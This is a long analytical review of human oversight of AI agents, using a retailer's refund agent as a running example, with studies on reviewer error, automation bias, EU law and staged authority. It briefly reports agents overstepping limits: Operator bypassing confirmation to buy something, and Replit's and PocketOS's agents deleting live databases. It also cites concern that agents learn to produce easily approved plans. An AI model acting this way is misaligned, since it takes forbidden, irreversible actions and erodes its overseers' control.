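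Short experiments on other tasks suggest the same. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions. After researchers took the AI away, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they would do alone. The retailer should therefore test whether its staff can take over with the agent switched off.

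*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments do not establish lasting skill loss. The experiments support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators better than her claim that experts' skills decay. The retailer's more urgent problem is probably new employees who never learn to judge damage claims.

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than people can follow and send so many approval requests that people stop reading them, and that using agents gives people less practice in critical thinking. They also describe a feedback loop in which a system trained on approvals from tired people may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. The retailer would create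 a similar loop if it retrained its classifier on every decision a supervisor let stand.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult, but it doesn't show that supervising causes lasting damage. The paper reports no new experiment, and the colonoscopy results show how uncertain the claim of lasting damage is.

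### Agents as first responders to outages

Engineers at software companies take turns being on call, day and night, to respond when a service fails. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that AI agents should respond first. Companies set their alarms to sound rarely because each one may wake an engineer. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals that nobody looks at now, close the false alarms, fix what it can and page an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product to do this.

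The proposal is attractive because many alarms need no action, and assembled evidence would give the engineer some of the current knowledge that Bainbridge thought a latecomer would lack. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The company's agent found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. But this is a supplier's account of its own product, and the engineer was involved from the start.

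Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to fix many outages but worries about an outage they cannot fix. An agent needs permission to change the live system to repair anything, and it may try several repairs that make the outage worse before anyone is called or notices. Engineers then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent is still making more. For example, an agent might restart the retailer's slow payment service repeatedly, with each restart making the refund agent send unfinished payments again. The engineer would then have to deal with thousands of duplicate refunds as well as the slow service.

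Hochstein is making a prediction, not reporting a case, but it follows closely from Bainbridge's premises that people get only the problems the automation could not solve and have had little recent practice. If six engineers share 100 alarms a month, each handles about 17, but if an agent resolves 95 of them, each engineer handles fewer than one. Bainbridge counted frequent alarms as useful experience, so even tedious ones have some value.

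Tane suggests a trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates the noisiest alarm for two weeks, and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The trial is safe and takes few resources, and it would show whether the agent can handle routine alarms, but it would reveal little about Hochstein's worry. If a very difficult outage happens twice a year, a two-week trial has about a 7% chance of including one, and read-only access would prevent the agent from making that outage worse.

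Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, proposed a compromise in which the agent can read everything but needs a person's confirmation before it changes anything. It must first show what the change would do and give a reason. This prevents most of the damage that Hochstein describes, but someone must be called for every repair, even at night. Engineers would still need separate practice at diagnosing faults, because the agent would normally offer the first explanation.

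### Bainbridge's remedies in a refund department

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is regular manual work. If the refund team decided 100 randomly chosen requests by hand each day, only about five would be unusual damage claims, so each of the ten employees would get one every two days. Choosing 50 of these claims and 50 routine requests instead would give each person five unusual claims a day for the same five hours of work. Because Bainbridge thought people learn through use and feedback, the team should also find out which of its answers were right. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain part of the gain.

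New employees need more than this. The retailer could have them decide refunds by hand for three months before they start supervising the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular unaided work.

Bainbridge recommended simulators for training people to handle rare faults. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast physical reactions requires a realistic one. Refund supervisors don't need fast reactions, so a copy of the dashboard, loaded with a past day's requests and with payments switched off, would be enough. An instructor could make order values arrive in cents instead of dollars, and the team would have to notice the error, decide whether to stop the agent, and list the affected customers. The fault should develop over several hours of simulated time, because Bainbridge warned that still pictures cannot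 teach people to recognise changes. Four half-day exercises a year would take the team of ten about 160 hours, compared with about 1,800 hours for the daily manual work.

Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The retailer's exercises should therefore include some faults that its written procedures don't cover.

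Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The retailer can reduce this loss of trust by telling staff that some errors are planted and revealing each one afterwards. It should also keep the results out of performance reviews, since Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance.

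When time is short, the retailer's hourly spending limit can stop payments automatically. Bainbridge also suggested well-practised actions that give people time to think. Here, a supervisor who notices a problem before the limit takes effect should be practised in pausing all payments before trying to diagnose it. At each change of shift, the outgoing supervisor could spend 15 minutes explaining recent policy changes, open faults and unusual claims, much as plant operators used to arrive early.

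Bainbridge's last resort, not building the process at all, applies only when a failure would be both unacceptable and too fast for any reliable response. An ordinary wrong refund falls far short of that threshold, but an agent that could change every customer's bank details and pay them all within seconds might meet it. Unlike reactor designers, the retailer can slow the process down, for instance by delaying every change of bank details for a day. A trading firm such as Knight Capital cannot add a day's delay without losing the business. If a failure could ruin the firm and it cannot make its automatic halt dependable, it should not run the system.

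## People as reviewers of individual decisions

A reviewer has a narrower job than a supervisor and deals with one decision at a time. Reviewers overturn some correct decisions as well as wrong ones, though companies often add them assuming that a second look can only remove mistakes.

### When review adds errors

Suppose staff review all 10,000 of the refund agent's daily decisions. They catch 60% of its 200 errors, which removes 120 and leaves 80. They also overturn 3% of its 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294. Customers now get 374 wrong decisions a day instead of 200, and 71% of the reviewers' interventions are mistakes.

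Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d × p > f × (1 − p), or f < d × p / (1 − p).

If the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong (p) and reviewers catch 60% of those errors (d), review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers overturn less than about 1.2% of the correct decisions (f). Even if reviewers caught every error, that limit would rise to only 2%. If engineers cut the agent's error rate to 0.5%, reviewers who catch 60% of errors have to keep f below 0.3%, so a more accurate agent is harder to improve through review.

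The result changes if staff review only the decisions most likely to be wrong. In the earlier abstention example, the 500 most doubtful requests contained about 110 of the day's 200 errors. That example assumed that reviewers were right 98% of the time, whatever the agent had decided, but the table uses the weaker reviewers described here.

| Decisions reviewed | Agent's errors among them | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions that day | Break-even for f |
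|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 | 1.2% |
| The 500 most doubtful | 110 | 66 | 12 | 146 | 17% |
| 500 at random | 10 | 6 | 15 | 209 | 1.2% |

Reviewing the doubtful requests works because 22% of those decisions are wrong, so a decision that reviewers overturn is much more likely to have been wrong. If the agent's confidence scores are no better than chance, review slightly increases the number of errors, as the last row shows.

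Some errors do more harm than others, and counting errors hides the difference. Suppose that each day the agent approves 100 payments above $1,000, five of them wrongly. The same reviewers would stop three of the five and hold up about three good ones. The number of errors would hardly change, but the retailer would keep at least $3,000, and about three customers would have to wait for the mistake to be corrected.

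### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer shows this bias by approving an agent's recommended refund for a lamp reported as smashed when the warehouse's photograph shows it intact. Relying on the agent is justified when it is usually right and nothing in the file suggests otherwise. The opposite error to automation bias is rejecting a good recommendation, perhaps because the reviewer distrusts the software or remembers its last mistake.

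A retailer can't tell whether reviewers are catching errors from how often they agree with the agent. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers agree with 98%. They may have overturned exactly the 200 wrong decisions, leaving no errors. Or they may have overturned 200 decisions at random, which would correct about four errors and make about 196 correct decisions wrong, leaving about 392 errors. The retailer can find out which is happening only by using cases with known answers.

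*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes evidence of both errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, though experienced radiologists were affected less. If refund reviewers caught only 20% to 45% of the agent's errors, their break-even rate for wrongful overturning would be 0.4% to 0.9%. The review also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice. The mammogram result doesn't show whether people would do better without suggestions, because that depends on how often the suggestions are wrong.

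### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

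The average conceals a large difference between two situations. Where people were better alone, adding the AI produced a result better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, adding people made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
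|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their hypothesis fits the arithmetic above, since a reviewer needs to recognise the agent's errors without changing its correct decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer from the same results that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI working alone, and people judging hotel reviews still did much better with the AI than without it.

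These experiments resemble the retailer's situation in one respect, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Choices among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while writing and other creative tasks showed a small gain that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers who had no further stake in the outcome. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are analyzed.

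The finding might therefore have applied only to older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers with almost no overlap with the first set. They again found that people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but that the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, agreement between two quite different sets of papers is fairly good evidence that the shortfall is real.

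A retailer planning to have staff review its agent's decisions should first measure how accurate the staff are on the same kinds of requests without the agent. If they are more accurate than the agent on damage claims but less accurate on routine returns, their review is likely to improve decisions on the claims and worsen those on the returns.

### Recruiters and recommended candidates

A good AI system can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with advice from AI. Those who received high-quality advice were less careful and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

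In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters in their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. From April 2023 to July 2025, software showed recruiters 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, and they could look through the list or skip it and search for themselves. Recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender. The data cover 58,765 vacancies. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

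| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through searches made after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists. There is good evidence that the combination beat the software alone, since recruiters who chose from the recommendations ended up with a more balanced group than the software's own top choices. The evidence that it beat recruiters working alone is weaker. The two averages differ by 0.041, though the paper's text gives the gap as 0.063, which matches its comparison for the later searches. Recruiters also chose which lists to look at. The software's top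 recommendations scored 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. A good part of the difference may therefore come from differences between the vacancies.

The study also measures gender balance rather than accuracy. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers hired, and a balanced list can still omit the best applicant. The study does show that reviewers can improve something that the designers didn't build the model to optimise.

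### Approving work that AI agents produce

Software companies keep unusually complete records of people approving work by AI agents. A developer, or an agent working for one, proposes a code change in a pull request, and a colleague normally approves it before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI. The share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) did not rise.

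In the same period, the number of proposed changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | April 2026 or nearby |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of changes tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without comment.

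The flat revert rate does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to fix it by removing the change. Some of the reviews may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. He and his colleagues point out that reverts miss outages, code that becomes harder to maintain, and defects that engineers repair in other ways. They read the flat rate only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so others may not get the same result. The retailer would make the equivalent mistake if it cut reviews by half and took a steady number of complaints as proof that nothing was lost, since wrongful payments rarely lead to complaints.

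*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public GitHub projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it probably reflects the habits of some very active developers more than a general tendency to review AI's work less often. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%, so their work was already reviewed less often before they had agents.

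Both studies show that changes get less review as output grows, but neither measures how many bad changes reviewers let through. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code, which suggests how much careful checking may still miss.

### What a reviewer needs

The first limit on human review is time. Ten people working eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. If they had to approve all 10,000 refund decisions, they would have about 29 seconds for each, which is enough to compare a payment with an order but not to read a dispute. If they reviewed only the 500 doubtful requests, they would have more than nine minutes for each.

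A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. If approving takes one click but overturning requires a written justification and a manager's signature, staff who are behind on their daily target will approve. The retailer should make approving and overturning take about the same effort, and it shouldn't treat a low number of overturned decisions as a sign of good work.

A reviewer, like a second model, probably benefits more from evidence that the agent didn't use than from extra time. The warehouse's photograph or a phone call to the customer can help the reviewer make the right decision when the agent is wrong.

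Having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the agent's can also help. In the example above, reviewers who saw the agent's decisions on the 500 doubtful requests missed 44 errors and introduced 12 new ones, leaving 56 wrong decisions. If the same people would get fewer than 56 wrong (about 11%) when deciding alone, the retailer should hide the agent's answer until they have decided. It can then reveal the answer and ask them to look again at any request where they and the agent disagree.

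Reviewers, like supervisors, need feedback. The retailer could send each reviewer a short weekly list of cases where later evidence showed whether the decision was right, including decisions the reviewer approved.

### Tests of possible remedies

Explanations and confidence scores are the most common aids for reviewers. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both measures in the 2026 analysis.

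Another approach is to make reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation, using features that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists them among the attempts to reduce over-reliance and cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. One forcing design in the experiment asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A retailer that introduces one should expect its reviewers to complain, and should check that they aren't entering a token first answer to get past the screen.

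Of these studies, Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest to testing planted errors, because recruiters stayed more alert when their AI was visibly imperfect. Planted errors might have a similar effect without making the agent worse, as long as software cancels them before any money moves. None of these studies planted errors in a live review queue, so their effect on alertness there is a reasonable guess, though their value for measurement is more certain.

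*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs its own evidence. A company first assesses how risky the agent would be without review, then tests whether the review works. The retailer could test its reviewers by mixing 200 wrong decisions and 1,000 correct ones, all with settled answers, into the ordinary queue over several months. The wrong decisions would show what share of errors reviewers catch, to within about seven percentage points. Reviewers who overturn 3% of correct decisions should overturn about 30 of the 1,000, compared with 12 at the break-even rate, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. The test would take about 60 hours at three minutes a case. Spreading the cases out is important because a batch in which one decision in six is wrong would make reviewers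 more suspicious than usual.

To test a remedy, the retailer could randomly assign half the reviewers to decide before seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two groups on the same planted cases.

### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness. Ordinary refund decisions are not on the high-risk list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

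The awareness requirement is modest, because the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and doesn't require a lender to check whether its reviewers create more errors than they remove. It requires separate judgements only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

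These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The article's wording did not change.

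Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or job application will usually qualify, while refusing a $40 refund probably won't. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

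The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI systems will escape these protections because someone is nominally involved, and that outsiders will know little about what that person does. However, the EU's Court of Justice limited this exemption in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

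A separate set of proposals would have amended the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a looser rule. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change by March 2026.

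### Legitimacy and appeal

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can do it. In Green's view, such rules give agencies a "loophole" for adopting flawed systems and avoiding blame for the harm. For example, a manager at the retailer could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every decision, even though the reviewers nearly double the number of mistakes.

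Review has purposes besides reducing errors. Someone who has been refused a loan may be owed a hearing from a person who can listen and give reasons, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. Naming a responsible employee also gives the applicant somebody to hold to account. Ji argues that debates about oversight focus too much on whether the professional exercises sound judgement, and too little on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

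These are good reasons for letting people appeal, but they don't justify having an employee quickly approve every case. An employee with 29 seconds per decision can't hear anyone out, and it would be unfair to name that employee as responsible for a mistake they had no real chance to prevent.

Reviewing appeals can also correct more errors than it introduces. Suppose 100 of the agent's 200 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and half of those customers appeal, along with 150 customers who were correctly refused. A quarter of the appeals are then justified. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrongful refusals among them correct 30 errors, so they reduce the total as long as they wrongly overturn fewer than 20% of the 150 correct refusals. Customers can also send photographs or receipts that the agent never saw. However, appeals will not reveal wrongful payments, and they favour people who have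 the time and confidence to complain. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often know less about how institutions work. The retailer should therefore keep checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appeals.

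## Dividing tasks and limiting a system's authority

Human review takes time and can add errors, so a company has to decide which parts of a job need a person. Engineers have tried to decide this by comparing what people and machines do well, and by ranking systems by how much they may do without a person's approval. Both approaches were developed decades before the machine-learning systems that firms now want to apply them to.

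### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It includes a list of what each side does better:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
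| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

At the retailer, this would give the dates and amounts to software and the disputed parcels to staff.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) object in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the first half stands for "men are better at, machines are better at") that such lists treat automation as a simple swap. In practice, a machine that takes over one task changes the remaining tasks and creates new ones. Suppose 9,500 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests are routine refunds, which take staff 2.5 minutes each, and the other 500 are unusual damage claims, which take 12.5 minutes because of the phone calls. Together they take 500 hours.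 Automating the refunds removes 95% of the requests but only 79% of the work. The remaining staff spend all day on damage claims, and somebody also has to audit the software and correct its mistakes.

Learned systems cause a different problem, because they change which abilities belong in each of the two columns. Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines". A classifier now perceives patterns and generalises from examples, which Fitts's list put on the human side. A language-model agent may give different answers to the same request, which people did not expect of a machine in 1951. A manager also cannot tell from the type of task whether people or the AI will do better. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled, people beat the AI at classifying birds and lost to it at spotting fake hotel reviews. The retailer would have to test its staff and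 its agent on the same kinds of requests, and test them again whenever the model changes.

### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000):

| Level | What the computer does |
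|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people |

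The 2000 paper added that a system can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. It separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Three designs for the refund system show the difference:

| Function | File assistant | Recommender | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects the order, photographs and courier record | Same | Same |
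| Analysing | Staff read the file | Estimates whether the claim is valid | Same |
| Choosing | Staff choose (level 1) | Suggests one decision (level 4) | Chooses |
| Acting | Staff pay | Pays if staff approve (level 5) | Pays after an hour unless a supervisor objects (level 6) |

A system can operate at a different level in practice from the one it was designed for. If the paying agent makes 8,000 payments a day, about 333 fall due every hour, and a supervisor can read perhaps 20 files in that time. The supervisor has no practical chance to veto the other 94%, so for those payments the agent is working at level 7 or above. The recommender has the same weakness if staff approve its suggestions without reading them.

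An agent can also change level during a task, for example by asking for confirmation before one payment but not before the next. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorized purchase. A single level for the whole agent therefore means little, and it makes more sense to set a level for each action and have other software enforce it.

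### Cost and reversibility

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to consider first how automation would affect the people working with it, and then how reliable it was and what consequences its errors would have. The advice about consequences applies almost unchanged to learned systems, because it doesn't depend on whether the person or the system is more capable. A system should have limited authority where its errors would be serious and hard to undo.

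For payments, the retailer can work out roughly where advance approval starts to be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, A the amount, r the share of wrongly paid money that the retailer later recovers, and c the cost of a review. Leaving aside the good payments that reviewers hold up, approval is worthwhile when

p × d × A × (1 − r) > c.

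With p = 2%, d = 60% and c = $5, the threshold is $417 if the retailer never gets money back. If it recovers half, the threshold doubles to $833. The same reasoning, with less arithmetic, covers the agent's other actions:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Almost none | Not needed | Acts alone |
| Refund $40 | $40 | Sometimes | Acts alone, with a sample audited |
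| Refund $1,500 | $1,500 | Sometimes | Staff approve first |
| Change bank details | Later payments may go to a thief | Only before the next payment | Customer confirms, and a day passes |
| Delete order records | Evidence for many claims is lost | Only from a backup | No access |

### How companies limited agents in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 responses, and analysed the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

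Of these deployed agents, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of cases, another language model in 52%, and fixed rules in 42%. The researchers describe human evaluation as the primary method, although respondents could choose several. Among these teams, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

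Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their systems by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, in a closed test environment. Fifteen teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions. Many companies started with their own employees as users, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by.

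These percentages are uncertain. Every survey question was optional, so the figure on steps is based on 60 answers and the figure on human checking on only 31. Even with random sampling, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers found interviewees through their professional networks, mostly in the Americas, and recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit, an online course and social media. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

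They also conclude that teams achieve reliability through simple, controlled designs. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of agents that failed or had looser limits, so it cannot show that the limits made these systems succeed. The number of steps is also a poor measure of authority. An agent that reads 30 documents and drafts a reply can do little harm, while the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with one command.

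Practice may also have changed since these interviews. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind current ones. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people were reviewing a smaller share of code changes by spring 2026. This is only one company and one kind of work, but it suggests that firms loosen these limits as output grows, whether or not they decide to.

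### Staged authority in Utah

A more deliberate approach gives a system little authority at first and extends it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer a questionnaire and photograph their faces. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) describes the company's three stages. The last column applies the 3/n rule to a stage in which physicians find no errors.

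| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription independently before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | All later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the sample |

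On Sheridan's scale, the software moves from level 5 to level 7 after the first stage. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients. If so, 600 clean cases would lower the bound to 0.5%.

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement requirement, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Software that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time has an 18% chance of meeting that requirement. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the software is wrong, since physicians often disagree with each other. But physicians who see the software's prescription before forming their own view may agree too easily.

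The condition about serious adverse events is reassuring only if such events are fairly common. If the software caused one such event per 10,000 patients, there would be a 94% chance of seeing none among the first 600. After that, a physician looks at only a tenth of ordinary cases. The rule about side effects helps a great deal here because it directs attention to patients who report harm. It helps less when the software mistakes another skin condition for acne and the cream doesn't work. Weekly check-ins should catch some of those cases because patients who aren't improving go to a clinician.

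The plan is reasonable mostly because its scope is narrow. It covers adults with mild to moderate acne, and anything other than a topical treatment goes to a clinician, so a typical error wastes a month. The evidence doesn't extend to harder cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL of hopes to include patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of such "scope creep" in an earlier Utah pilot, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Each extension should start again at the first stage.

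In that earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. Finding no errors in the second phase would put the error rate below about 0.3%. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If that means reviewing 100 of the 1,000 patients, finding no errors would only put the rate below about 3%. Staged authority works only if people are willing to keep a system at each stage for as long as the evidence requires. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase.

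The retailer can't copy the Utah numbers directly because its agent would handle 100 requests in 15 minutes and 500 in little more than an hour, all from the same morning. Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and the retailer also needs a minimum period, long enough to include a weekend, a sale and a late delivery. It should also decide in advance what would return the agent to the previous stage. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, which is simpler than arguing about a threshold after something has gone wrong.

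### Limits the agent cannot change

A developer can instruct an agent never to pay more than $100, but the agent may lose the instruction, misread it or follow a customer's message instead. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. By contrast, if an agent's login lacks permission to delete records, the agent cannot delete them, whatever it concludes.

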